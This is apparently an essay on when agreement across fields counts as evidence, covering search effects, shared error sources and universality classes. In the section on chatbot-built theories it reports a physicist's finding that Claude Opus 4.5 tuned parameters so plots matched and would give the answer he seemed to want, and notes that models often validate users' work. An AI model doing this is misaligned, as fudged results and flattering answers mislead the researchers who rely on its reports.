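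Looking through other fields for ideas that match a theory is the same kind of search. Suppose a false theory has a 10% chance of fitting each field, a true one has a 90% chance, and the theory's defender announces "at least five fields agree" whenever at least five do.

| Fields searched | Chance that a false theory fits five or more | Likelihood ratio of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | about 59,000 |
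| 10 | 0.16% | about 610 |
| 20 | 4.3% | about 23 |
| 50 | 57% | about 1.8 |
| 100 | 98% | about 1.02 |

After a search of 50 fields, the announcement's likelihood ratio is at most about 1.8. That is 1/0.57, where 1 assumes a true theory is certain to fit at least five fields and 0.57 is the chance that a false one does. The announcement is the same in every row of the table, but it ranges from overwhelming evidence to almost none.

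The two freedoms also compound. If generous interpretation raises the false theory's chance of fitting from 10% to 30% per field, a search of only 20 fields will find five or more fits 76% of the time, and the ratio will be about 1.3.

In practice, even the theory's defender doesn't know exactly how many fields he searched for parallels. He may have read about immunology, seen no parallel and forgotten it. By contrast, researchers who compare every layer of one neural network with every layer of another know how many comparisons they made.

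Physicists also disagree about how much searching to count. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, note that a graduate student might count only the range she scanned herself, while the head of the experiment might count every analysis the collaboration has done. The same excess could seem noteworthy to the student and unremarkable to her boss. Grosso and colleagues leave the choice of range open but insist that researchers state which one they used.

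For theories that span many fields, the wider count should include other people's theories. Suppose that 1,000 people each invent a false theory and try it on ten fields. If each theory has a 10% chance of fitting any given field by luck, one or two of them will fit at least five. The public is likely to hear only about those.

### Commitments that restore the evidence

The most basic remedy is to write down, before looking at a field, what would count against the theory there. Popper asked for this in a footnote about psychoanalysts, who he thought had never agreed on what a patient could do to refute psychoanalysis itself. A defender of the power-seeking theory might write that economics counts against it if most large firms give their spare cash to shareholders instead of expanding. This might be hard to write, because it requires deciding what "power" means for a firm.

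Evidence from psychology gives a rough idea of how much commitment matters. Some journals publish Registered Reports, for which reviewers assess the study plan before the researchers collect data. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper had a positive result in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for Registered Reports, which would explain part of the gap. Scheel and colleagues think the format plausibly contributes too, by reducing selective publication, false positives or both.

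The next remedy is to settle the list of fields before testing the theory, preferably by letting a critic choose it. A defender who has already searched 50 fields can treat them as the source of the idea and ask a critic to name five new ones. If the theory fits all five under rules that he wrote down beforehand, the ratio is back to 59,000. Physicists handled the 750-gigaelectronvolt excess this way. As *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) explains, the data from 2016 alone, at that one energy, gave a test that needed no correction for searching, and they showed no noticeable excess.

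Defenders should also report the misses. Five fits out of 50 fields means 45 misses, and if a true theory fits 90% of fields, each miss divides the odds by 9 just as each fit multiplies them by 9. The complete record would then count overwhelmingly against the theory. Even if a defender claims that a true theory fits only 30% of fields, the record still counts against the theory by more than 300 to 1, because each fit multiplies the odds by 3 and each miss multiplies them by about 0.78.

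Finally, specialists who don't know the theory should decide what each case shows, so that they can't lean toward the answer that would help it. Critics can also use blinding to measure the theory's flexibility. They could mix real findings with invented opposite ones and ask the theory's defenders which ones fit, without telling them which are real. If the defenders accept 80% of the invented findings, the ratio for each real fit can't exceed 1.25.

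A dispute about religion and history shows how much a result can depend on how researchers code their data. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used a large historical database to test whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies to form. They reported that such gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Beheim and colleagues (2019) found that the team had coded missing observations as known absences, and that these made up 61% of the outcome data. When they made a minimal correction for a separate bias in the dates when such gods first appear in the record, the gods came before complex societies.

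Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, they correct the errors and report that their main findings do not change significantly. Much of the dispute concerned how to treat the blanks, so blind coding alone would not have prevented it. The team also needed to write a rule for blanks before anyone knew which rule would help the hypothesis.

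### Theories built with chatbots

A chatbot can now search fifty fields for parallels to a theory within minutes, and it can usually find some reading of each field that agrees with the theory. This makes it much easier to pick both the fields and the readings that fit.

By 2025 the results had become common enough that the LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a guide for people who believe they have made a discovery with the help of a large language model. Its warning signs include combining elements from several fields and using words such as "fractal", "emergent" and "coherence". The guide recommends asking a different model, with memory turned off, for a critique of the theory. The suggested prompt doesn't reveal that the theory is the user's own, because models often validate a user's work instead of criticizing it. Before seeing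 the answer, the user should decide how much weight to give it. The guide's next steps are to state a specific hypothesis, register a prediction in advance and design an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

In the discussion under the guide, eggsyntax tried the prompt on three posts that LessWrong's moderators had rejected. The models judged two of them to have little scientific validity. The third, a jargon-heavy plan for building general intelligence out of existing techniques, did better. GPT-5-Thinking called it a measured plan, while Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the individual parts but saw no reason to think combining them would produce general intelligence. These answers are sensible, but three rejected posts can't show how reliable a model's verdict is. That would also require testing how often the models approve of theories that turned out to be right.

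One commenter objected that the guide's standards were too narrow, since scientists also do good work by explaining existing results or simplifying a known theory. The commenter is right, and Worrall also holds that old facts can count as evidence. The commenter's test was whether the person knows the current state of the field. A former physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons applies a similar test to the amateur breakthroughs that readers send him. He argues that if these readers had read the field's papers, they would know a better person to send their work to.

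None of this justifies dismissing a discovery because an AI made it. In 2026, someone at Anthropic had a Claude model work on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros fit the hypothesis. According to the 4gravitons blog, about six hundred attempts failed to prove it, but one of them raised the figure to 67.2%. That many attempts would ruin the evidence for an analogy, but they don't weaken a proof, because an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing a careful check, however many others the model tried first.

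Anthropic also used Claude to complete a particle theory calculation that the blogger had publicly posed as a challenge. The calculation cost about $1,000, and he notes that the answer was particularly easy to verify.

Some results are neither proofs nor easy to verify. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation about the debris from particle collisions. The model produced a professional-looking draft in three days, with plots in which theory and simulation agreed. Schwartz discovered that it had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match, and that the central formula was wrong. When he pressed it long enough, it would give him the answer he seemed to want. The finished paper contains a new theorem, and it is sound because he knew which standard checks to demand and went through the calculations himself. He also had GPT and Gemini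 check Claude's work and took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms.

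## Find out what the fields and their interpreters share

The three chatbots that missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation came from different companies, but they had probably been trained on much of the same text, so they may have been prone to the same mistakes. Schwartz could check the physics himself, but someone who hears that economics, biology and neuroscience all support a theory usually can't check all three. She needs to know whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

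A shared source of error is a method, assumption, dataset or interpreter that could produce agreement between fields even if the theory were false. Fields that study different subjects can share such a source. Biologists, for example, borrowed game theory from economics to explain fights between animals, so agreement between the two fields about conflict may come from a single idea. The same person may also have interpreted the findings of both fields.

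### Different methods and independent evidence

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, separate two meanings of "independent". Lines of evidence have what they call ontic independence if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, as a light microscope and an electron microscope do. Conditional independence, as before, means that one line tells us nothing about another once we know whether the theory is true. For a theory H and two lines of evidence E₁ and E₂, this requires two equations:

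P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one shows that, when the two lines are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio for both together is the ratio for E₁ times the ratio for E₂. Materials and instruments don't appear in the derivation, so knowing that two lines used different equipment isn't enough to justify multiplying their ratios.

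Conditionally independent lines of evidence can still be correlated for someone who doesn't know whether the theory is true. Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and fits each field 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Before anyone looks, each field has a 50% chance of fitting. After one field fits, the theory is 90% likely to be true, and the chance that the next field fits rises to 82%. This correlation is harmless because it comes entirely from uncertainty about whether the theory is true. A harmful correlation would remain even for someone who knew that the theory was false.

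Results that depend on each other only if the theory is true support it even more strongly than independent results do, as with the constant that several fields share. Stegenga and Menon therefore treat conditional independence as sufficient but not necessary for evidence to add up. They also warn that researchers can rarely be sure that results are conditionally independent.

### A false organelle and a true gene

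In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists found what looked like a new structure in *Bacillus* bacteria, a small membrane bag. Fitz-James named it the mesosome in 1960 and suggested that it was an organelle, a working part of the cell, found in many kinds of bacteria. He had preserved his samples with several techniques and seen mesosomes under both light and electron microscopes. He also claimed to see them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists then purified mesosomes from several species, and in the 1970s researchers were still trying to work out their function.

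Most biologists eventually concluded that mesosomes did not exist in healthy cells and that sample preparation had created them. Stegenga and Menon explain that Fitz-James's lines of evidence relied on the same preparation technique. Changing the microscope could not reveal the mistake, because preparation had already damaged the sample. New ways of preserving bacteria helped expose the mistake. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen also found that researchers had counted agreement between methods as support but attributed disagreement to differences in experimental setup.

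A shared step can also weaken the evidence for a true conclusion. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published evidence that genes might consist of DNA. Biologists knew that harmless live bacteria could turn deadly when injected into mice along with dead bacteria of a deadly strain. Something in the dead bacteria was transforming the live ones, and most biologists expected it to be a protein. Avery's team purified the substance and studied it in six ways. Its chemical composition, molecular weight, absorption of ultraviolet light and movement in an electric field all matched DNA. An enzyme that breaks down DNA stopped it from transforming bacteria, while enzymes that break down proteins and RNA had no effect.

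Critics replied that the purified substance might still contain a little protein, which could be causing the effect. The chemical tests of the time could miss as much as 5% protein, and nucleic acid might have shielded the protein from the enzymes. All six analyses used material the team had purified in the same way, so the objection applied to all of them. It was a reasonable objection to the evidence, although the critics turned out to be wrong about the substance.

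Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that would make every line of evidence fit whether or not the theory is true. Even a false theory will then fit everything at least 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, no matter how many lines of evidence are added. The five fits that earlier gave a ratio of about 59,000 when treated as independent would now give a ratio of only about 6.

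This also shows which shared assumptions a critic can ignore. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any real lines of evidence have completely separate theoretical backgrounds, but they say the overlap does no harm if the shared theory is well established. Two instruments that both rely on wave optics are an example. An assumption with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong limits the ratio to a million, which hardly matters.

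### Two clues that together point the other way

Ontically independent evidence can even support a theory piece by piece and count against it as a whole. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, a detective has a list of suspects, half of whom live in La Jolla, California. At the scene she finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both certainly from the murderer. She then learns how common these traits are among the suspects:

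| | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Each clue alone has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. A detective who multiplied the ratios would get 2.25 and a probability of about 69%. But the murderer has both traits, and that combination is twice as common among the suspects from elsewhere, so the correct ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, which lowers the probability to 33%.

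The laboratory methods for hair and blood share nothing important, so a check for shared methods would miss the dependence, which is among the suspects themselves. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common. Still, anyone who combines two findings should ask how often the theory would lead to both at once, as well as how often it would lead to each.

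### One interpreter for every field

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the claim that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a theory more strongly. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this can fail even when the source of the evidence is probably reliable. Their model applies well to a person who reads about many fields and reports their findings to everyone else.

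Suppose a listener thinks a theory is 50% likely to be true. The theory makes one claim about each field. Each claim has a 33% chance of being correct if the theory is true and a 1% chance if it is false. An interpreter tells her whether each claim is correct. There is a 75% chance that he is reliable, in which case he is always right. If he is unreliable, there is a 33% chance that he calls every claim correct and a 67% chance that he calls every claim incorrect. The probability that he is unreliable and calls every claim correct is therefore 0.25 × 0.33, or about 0.08.

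He reports that the first field fits. The probability of this report is

if the theory is true: 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.0825 = 0.33

if the theory is false: 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.0825 = 0.09

The likelihood ratio is about 3.7, which raises the listener's belief from 0.50 to 0.79. But she should also become more suspicious of the interpreter. The report had a probability of 0.21, averaged over the two cases, and 0.0825 of that came from the possibility that he sees fits everywhere. The probability that he is biased therefore rises from 0.08 to 0.0825/0.21, or about 0.39.

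Then he reports that a second, very different field fits too. The probability of both reports is

if the theory is true: 0.75 × 0.33² + 0.0825 = 0.164

if the theory is false: 0.75 × 0.01² + 0.0825 = 0.083

The ratio for both reports is only about 2, so her belief falls from 0.79 to 0.67. Even if the theory is true, a reliable interpreter would find two fits only 11% of the time, while a biased one would always find them, so the probability of bias rises to 0.67.

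If a separate interpreter with an independent chance of bias had reported on the second field, she could have multiplied 3.7 by 3.7, and her belief would have risen to about 0.93. The gap gets wider if the same calculation continues to more fields:

| Fields reported to fit | Belief with one interpreter | Belief with a separate interpreter for each field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 67% | 93% |
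| 3 | 57% | 98% |
| 5 | 51% | 99.8% |

After five reports from one interpreter, the listener's confidence in the theory is almost back to its starting level, and she should be 98% sure that he sees fits everywhere.

Most cases are less extreme. In Claveau and Grenier's model, a second report from a shared source lowers belief in 28% of the possible combinations of settings. Real cases aren't spread evenly over those combinations, so 28% isn't the probability of a reversal in real life. A reversal also requires a fairly high chance that a claim is wrong even if the theory is true. If each claim had a 90% chance of being correct under a true theory and 10% under a false one, a second report from the same interpreter would raise the listener's belief from 83% to 88%, compared with 96% if the interpreters were separate. But Claveau and Grenier found that no level of trust in the source rules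 out reversals.

They also found that making two sources slightly more independent sometimes weakens the evidence. The joint paper measures partial independence the way Claveau did in earlier work, and the philosopher Jürgen Landes disputes that measure. He argues that it is inconsistent and that Claveau's original counterexamples disappear under a more natural one. In many of Landes's own models, though not all, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly.

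His objection doesn't affect the fall from 0.79 to 0.67, because the two reports in that example come from a fully shared source. Claveau and Grenier still accept the variety-of-evidence thesis as a rule of thumb. In their model, replacing a fully shared source with two fully independent ones always strengthens the evidence from two positive reports. So an author who has already surveyed five fields would usually strengthen the case for his theory more by asking other people to assess those fields than by surveying a sixth.

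### Evidence that rules out a rival

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is the discovery of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He first suspected that the grains' unusual size and shape explained the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then considered a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, and ruled these out by testing powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx.

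These experiments were far from independent. Brown suspended all the particles in water and watched them in much the same way. Even if the molecular explanation physicists later accepted had been false, seeing one kind of pollen move would have made him expect others to move. Still, taken together, the experiments were clearly informative.

Schupbach's explanation is that each new experiment ruled out a rival theory that the earlier ones had left open. On his account, a new line of evidence counts if we would expect the result under the favored theory and the opposite result under a surviving rival. The experiments can otherwise be almost identical.

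Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose someone in Brown's position gave a 10% probability to motion within the water, 40% to something peculiar to *Clarkia* grains and 50% to a vital force. Seeing other pollen move eliminates the *Clarkia* explanation and raises motion within the water to 10/60, or 17%. A hundred more species of pollen would leave it at 17%, because a vital force would move them all. One speck of moving mineral dust then eliminates the vital force, and only motion within the water remains. (A careful person would also reserve some probability for explanations that nobody had thought of.)

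This account also explains what went wrong with mesosomes. The important rival explanation was that preparing the samples had created them, and researchers couldn't rule that out by using a new microscope or studying a new species of bacteria. Similarly, if the rival to a theory of AI is that its author sees the same pattern everywhere, he can't rule that out by interpreting another field himself, but an assessment by specialists who have never heard of the theory could.

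Before Schupbach, Paul Horwich also explained the value of varied evidence by the rival hypotheses it eliminates. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, argues that Horwich's approach vindicates the variety-of-evidence thesis only within a narrow domain. For many reasonable definitions of variety, he constructs cases where the less varied evidence confirms more strongly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to score evidence for diversity without considering the rivals, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a new line of evidence would rule out a particular rival.

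Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that Schupbach's account fits experiments like Brown's, but denies that it covers agreement between models that make incompatible assumptions about the world. For example, two climate simulations might represent clouds in incompatible ways but both imply that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by more than 2°C. If the treatment of clouds matters to this result, at most one simulation can be right for good reasons, so they can't agree because both are accurate. If it doesn't matter, the simulations were bound to agree, and the second adds no support for the result. Harris concludes that a scientist who doesn't know whether the treatment of clouds matters can't use Schupbach's account either.

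That last step seems too quick. Such a scientist thinks the first result may have come from the way that simulation handles clouds. If it did, a simulation that handles clouds differently should have given a different result, so the agreement counts against this explanation. This looks like the kind of elimination that Schupbach describes. How much the agreement supports the prediction of warming depends on how far the scientist trusts the assumptions that the two simulations share.

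Harris argues more convincingly that agreement can be good evidence even if no single explanation covers all of it. Suppose that exactly one of ten people in a room saw a murder, and the other nine are each guessing among five suspects. A detective doesn't know which of them is the witness. If the first five people she questions all name the same suspect, the probability that he is guilty rises from 20% to 60%. If all ten name him, he is certainly guilty, because the witness must be among them. In another of Harris's examples, the people in the room have committed to giving the same answer whether or not they saw anything, so only the first answer can give the detective any evidence.

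### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Some people rely on many weak arguments for a similar reason. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, used to look for one relatively strong argument on each important question, but his views kept changing. He noticed that people with better judgment than his seemed to rely on many independent weak arguments. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has similarly defended weighing many perspectives without letting any of them dominate.

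Sinick's example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a student's expected income. He gave six weak arguments for it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more and that such a degree signals intelligence to employers. Each argument had a reasonable counterargument. If each counterargument had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, all six would succeed less than 2% of the time. Sinick settled on about 90% confidence in the claim, partly because some of the counterarguments overlapped.

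Weak arguments often fail together, which Sinick agreed was probably the most serious problem with his approach. He gave the example of an investor who likes a startup because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, talented people are moving into it, and the business plan looks sound. All four observations could come from a bubble, which would make the sector grow, attract the talent, and affect how the colleagues and the investor judge the company.

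Suppose there is a 20% chance that a single mistake undermines all six arguments about income, and that otherwise each has an independent 50% chance of failing. The chance that all six fail is then about 21%, compared with less than 2% if they had no shared weakness. Adding a hundred more arguments with the same weakness would not bring it below 20%.

Weak arguments are also easier to invent than strong ones, especially for a conclusion someone already likes. A person whose friends all believe a theory will hear dozens of weak arguments for it and few against it, even if both sides have equally many. The arguments may concern different fields, but the same friends selected them.

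One strong argument isn't necessarily safer, since a 20% chance of a fatal error limits it just as much. The many-arguments approach is right that several separate sources of support make a theory hard to overturn, but it takes a lot of them. Eleven conditionally independent lines of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 86, and anyone who has found eleven such lines should expect at least two of them to share a doubtful assumption.

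### Double-counting in a model of AI consciousness

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) had to combine far more than eleven lines in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They use 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things, to estimate how strongly the evidence suggests that various AI systems and animals are conscious. The indicators provide evidence about broader features, such as attention and intelligence, often through narrower subfeatures. Thirteen perspectives on consciousness then determine how much each feature matters. For the large language models of 2024, the evidence lowered the probability of consciousness from a starting value of 17% to about 8%, though the researchers warn against taking the 8% literally.

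They assume that indicators of the same subfeature are conditionally independent once we know whether a system has that subfeature. They call this unrealistic because many indicators have common causes, and they acknowledge the risk of counting the same evidence twice. To illustrate the mistake, they mention Wittgenstein's example of a man who checks a newspaper story he doubts by buying another copy of the same newspaper. If he bought a different newspaper that relied on the same wire report, he would learn a little more, but less than from an independent report.

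The model's layers reduce the problem. Suppose conscious systems are three times as likely as unconscious ones to have attention, and researchers run ten tests for attention. Even if the tests made them certain that a system has attention, the odds that it is conscious would only triple. If they instead treated the tests as ten independent pieces of evidence about consciousness, each doubling the odds, they would multiply the odds by 1,024.

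This safeguard doesn't help if two different features tend to occur together, because the model still counts both. Shiller and colleagues say that later versions could include correlations between features and between indicators. They also worry about the experts who estimated, for most indicators, how likely the language models were to have them. Some indicators are hard to judge neutrally. For example, whether a language model has consistent preferences depends partly on what counts as a preference. An expert who already doubts that machines can be conscious might lean toward "no" on dozens of such questions. Shiller and colleagues propose recruiting experts with diverse views and checking whether their ratings track their prior opinions about machine consciousness.

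### Count groups instead of lines

You can catch most double-counting without building a model with 206 indicators. For each line of evidence, you can write down where the data came from, which assumptions it requires, which ideas its field borrowed from another field, and who decided that it fits the theory. You can then cross out the items that are almost certainly sound, group the lines that share a doubtful item, and count each group once, using the ratio of its strongest line.

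Take the invented theory that animals and learning programs both hoard more when their supplies are less predictable. Suppose that its author offers five lines of evidence:

| Line of evidence | Doubtful item it depends on | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Animals store more food where the supply varies | Field counts of hidden food | A |
| Households save more when their income varies | An economic model of saving | B |
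| Firms hold more cash when their sales vary | The same economic model | B |
| A theory of foraging implies more storage where food varies | Mathematics borrowed from that model | B |
| Learning programs collect more where rewards vary | Simulated environments | C |

Suppose also that each line has a ratio of 3 and that a listener starts at 10%. If she counts five lines, the combined ratio is 243 and she ends at 96%. If she counts three groups, it is 27 and she ends at 75%.

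Counting each group once is slightly too strict. The household and cash data come from different records, so the cash data does protect against errors in the household data. If the listener thinks the economic model is very likely to be right, she can treat the two as nearly separate. If she seriously doubts the model, she could look for evidence on household saving that doesn't use it, which would form its own group.

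The table leaves out who decided that each line fits. If the theory's author chose and interpreted all five lines, and the listener doubts his judgment, all five belong to one group and she should stop at 25%. To justify the 75%, separate specialists who don't know the theory would have to assess each of the three groups and find that it fits.

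## Ask how many different mechanisms would produce the same pattern

If specialists confirm that animals, households and learning programs all hoard more when their supplies vary, the pattern is real, but it could have a different cause in each group. Animals might hoard by instinct, households because they plan ahead, and programs because of a quirk in how their designers reward them. Predicting whether a new AI system will hoard requires knowing the cause as well as the pattern.

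### What a bell curve leaves out

The most familiar shared pattern is the bell curve. The heights of adult men roughly follow it, and so do errors in astronomical measurements and the number of heads in a hundred coin flips. Nobody concludes that height and coins work the same way, because the central limit theorem explains the resemblance. Suppose a quantity is the sum of n independent contributions of the same kind, each with average μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread). As n grows, the distribution of the sum approaches a bell curve with

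average = nμ

standard deviation = σ√n

Nothing else about the contributions affects the final curve. The waiting time before a radioactive atom decays, for example, has a lopsided distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones. Its skewness, the usual measure of lopsidedness, is 2. The sum of n such waits has a skewness of 2/√n, which is only about 0.06 for 1,024 waits.

A bell curve is therefore some evidence that many small influences add up, but almost no evidence of what they are. If the influences multiply instead, their logarithms add up, so the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve. The result itself then has a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of large values that people often mistake for a power law.

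### Random typing and other routes to a power law

A quantity x follows a power law if the frequency of each value falls as a fixed power of that value:

p(x) = C × x^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly large values become rare, and C is a constant. In the best-known example, Zipf's law, the tenth most common word in a text appears about a tenth as often as the most common one, the hundredth about a hundredth as often, and so on.

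It would be natural to think that Zipf's law reveals something about how people communicate. But the psychologist George Miller pointed out that a monkey at a typewriter would produce nearly the same law. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives the derivation. Suppose the monkey hits the space bar a fifth of the time and otherwise hits one of 26 letters at random. Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26. It also makes any particular word 26/0.8, or 32.5, times rarer, because the monkey has to avoid the space bar and then hit the right letter. So a word 26 times further down the ranking is about 32.5 times rarer, where Zipf's law would make it 26 times rarer. Newman's formula for the exponent gives

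α = (2 ln 26 − ln 0.8) / (ln 26 − ln 0.8) ≈ 1.94

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) estimates the power-law exponent for word frequencies in *Moby Dick* at 1.95 ± 0.02. Gibberish has the same exponent, within the measurement error.

Newman still rejects random typing as an account of real language. If it were right, the number of different words would grow exponentially with word length, but most languages have hardly any very long words. The word lengths in *Moby Dick* are nothing like those random typing would produce, and word frequencies alone could not have revealed this mismatch.

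*Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) describes random typing as a kind of null hypothesis for Zipf's law, so a deeper explanation has to account for something random typing wouldn't produce. Another popular explanation is that languages save effort by giving common words short forms. But *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) points out that random typing also makes short words the most common, and is in a sense an optimal code. Evidence that common words are short therefore doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

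Newman describes several other ways to get a power law:

| Mechanism | How it works | Where researchers have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with random deaths | Groups grow exponentially and die at random times, so a few become huge | Incomes, city sizes |
| Division by a small number | A quantity sometimes passes near zero, which makes its inverse enormous | Fractional changes in a magnet's strength |
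| Random walk | A quantity drifts up and down by chance until it hits zero | How long groups of species survive |
| Rich get richer | Large groups attract new members in proportion to their size | Citations, city sizes |
| Critical point | Someone tunes a system to the boundary between two kinds of behavior | Clusters on a randomly colored grid |
| Self-organized criticality | A system's own growth and collapse keep it near such a boundary | Forest fires |

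*Universality of Zipf's Law* (2010) lists ten kinds of mechanism that researchers have proposed for Zipf's law alone. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) suggests that power laws may be so common "because many roads lead to them".

Even an exact numerical match can mislead. In the 1920s the statistician Udny Yule worked out what would happen if every species were equally likely to split in two and an occasional split founded a new genus. Large genera would then grow faster, and the exponent for genus sizes would be 2 + 1/m, where m + 1 is the average number of species per genus. In the data he used, flowering plants have about three species per genus, so m is 2 and the exponent should be 2.5, which matches the observed 2.5 ± 0.1. The theory had correctly predicted one measurement from another, but Newman thinks the agreement is probably luck because the theory leaves out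 extinction.

Finding power laws in more fields can't show which of these mechanisms produces them, just as testing more species of pollen couldn't have ruled out a vital force in Brown's experiments.

### Why fluids and magnets share exponents

Physicists have a much better reason to think that some shared patterns are more than a resemblance. When water boils in a sealed container, the liquid is denser than the steam above it. As the temperature and pressure rise, the two densities get closer, until they become equal at the critical point, about 374°C and 218 atmospheres.

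In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim collected density measurements for eight substances and found that one curve fitted them all. *Gas-Liquid Phase Transition in Statistical Mechanics* gives his formulas for the liquid and the gas. Subtracting one from the other gives

(liquid density − gas density) / critical density = 3.5 × (1 − T/Tc)^(1/3)

where T is the absolute temperature and Tc is its value at the critical point. The eight substances have different critical temperatures and densities, but the exponent is the same. Getting ten times closer to the critical temperature shrinks the gap to about 46% of its former size. The older theory of van der Waals has an exponent of 1/2, which would shrink it to 32%.

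Magnets behave the same way. In a uniaxial magnet, each atom's magnetism points up or down along a single axis. Heating the magnet weakens its overall magnetization, which vanishes at a critical temperature with the same exponent as in fluids. Physicists call this exponent β and calculate it from the three-dimensional Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbors.

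Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, calculated two related exponents very precisely. One, ν = 0.62997097, describes how far the influence of an arrow reaches near the critical point. The other, η = 0.036297612, describes how the influence fades with distance at the critical point itself. Standard relations then give

β = ν(1 + η)/2 ≈ 0.326

heat capacity exponent = 2 − 3ν ≈ 0.110

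The calculation uses no facts about water or iron. As Rychkov (2020) explains in *3D Ising Model*, it assumes that a system at its critical point looks the same at every scale and requires the relations between distant points to be consistent with one another. Together, these conditions rule out all but a tiny range of exponents.

*Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* compares the theory with experiments on fluids, mixtures and magnets. Measured heat capacity exponents for fluids include 0.1075, 0.1084 and 0.111. Two experiments on the densities of fluids gave β as 0.324 and 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002, so at least one of the stated errors must be too small. The paper concludes that the results "substantially agree" despite small discrepancies.

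### How details drop out

The theory that explains this agreement is called renormalization. It works out what a system looks like as someone zooms out. For a grid of arrows, the steps are roughly these:

1. Divide the grid into cubes two arrows wide, so that each cube holds eight arrows.
2. Replace each cube with one arrow that points the way most of the eight do, and settle ties at random.
3. Work out how the new arrows would have to influence each other to produce the same large-scale patterns.
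4. Treat the new arrows as a grid of their own and start again.

Most details of the original grid matter less after each round. Suppose arrows influence their second-nearest neighbors as well as their nearest ones. If each round halves the effect of this extra influence, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. (Adding more waiting times together reduced their lopsidedness in a similar way.) Rychkov uses this extra influence as an example of a change that alters an overall constant but not the exponents.

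A few quantities grow instead. With the value of ν above, each round multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 2^(1/ν), or about 3. A magnet just below its critical temperature therefore looks, in blocks twice as wide, like a magnet three times as far below it, once physicists multiply its magnetization by 2^((1 + η)/2), or about 1.43. So tripling the distance multiplies the magnetization by about 1.43. Since 3^0.326 is about 1.43, β ≈ 0.326 for every material whose other details fade.

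Zooming out doesn't change the number of dimensions, because cubes from a three-dimensional grid form another three-dimensional grid. It also preserves symmetry. If flipping every arrow leaves the energy the same, flipping every block does too. A fluid has this symmetry only approximately, since a liquid isn't an exact mirror image of its gas, but the difference fades as you zoom out.

Physicists say that systems with the same exponents belong to the same universality class, and the theory specifies which systems belong to each. Up-and-down arrows on a flat sheet have a β of exactly 1/8, while magnets whose atoms can point in any direction in space have a β of about 0.37. The number of quantities you have to adjust to reach the critical point also matters. Rychkov notes that a fluid has two, temperature and pressure, which fits the Ising class.

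These claims could have failed, and for a while some physicists thought they had. The usual argument assumes that forces fade quickly with distance, but the electrical forces in a fluid of charged particles reach much further. Early experiments suggested that some of these fluids followed the older theory, in which β is 1/2. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* reports that physicists now generally agree that all of them belong to the Ising class, although some may show it only extremely close to the critical point. Even with that qualification, an experiment could still contradict the theory, because the measured exponent should move toward 0.326 as experiments get closer to the critical point.

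### What a shared class lets someone infer

Someone who knows that a new fluid belongs to the Ising class can predict its exponents. The reverse inference is much weaker. An exponent of 0.326 suggests three dimensions and an up-or-down symmetry, but it is equally likely in a fluid and a magnet, so it is not evidence for one kind of microscopic detail over another.

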